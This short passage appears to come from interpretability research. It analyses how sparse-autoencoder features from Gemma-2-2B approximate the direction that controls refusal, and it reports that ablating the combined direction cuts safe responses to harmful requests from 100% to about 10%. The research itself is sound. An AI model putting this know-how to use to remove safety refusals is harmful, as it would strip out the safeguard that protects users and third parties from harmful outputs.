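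Their main example is refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They selected the 64 features that harmful requests activated most in the chat model, relative to harmless ones, and combined them to approximate the direction known to control refusal. Removing the combined direction cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Features selected the same way from the base model cut it only to about 70%, and only five of the 64 features were in both sets. A list of features that exist only in the chat model would miss all 64 chat-model features, because they came from an autoencoder trained on the base model. But the combined direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, which leaves about three quarters of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. Some of that remainder could be new to the chat model.
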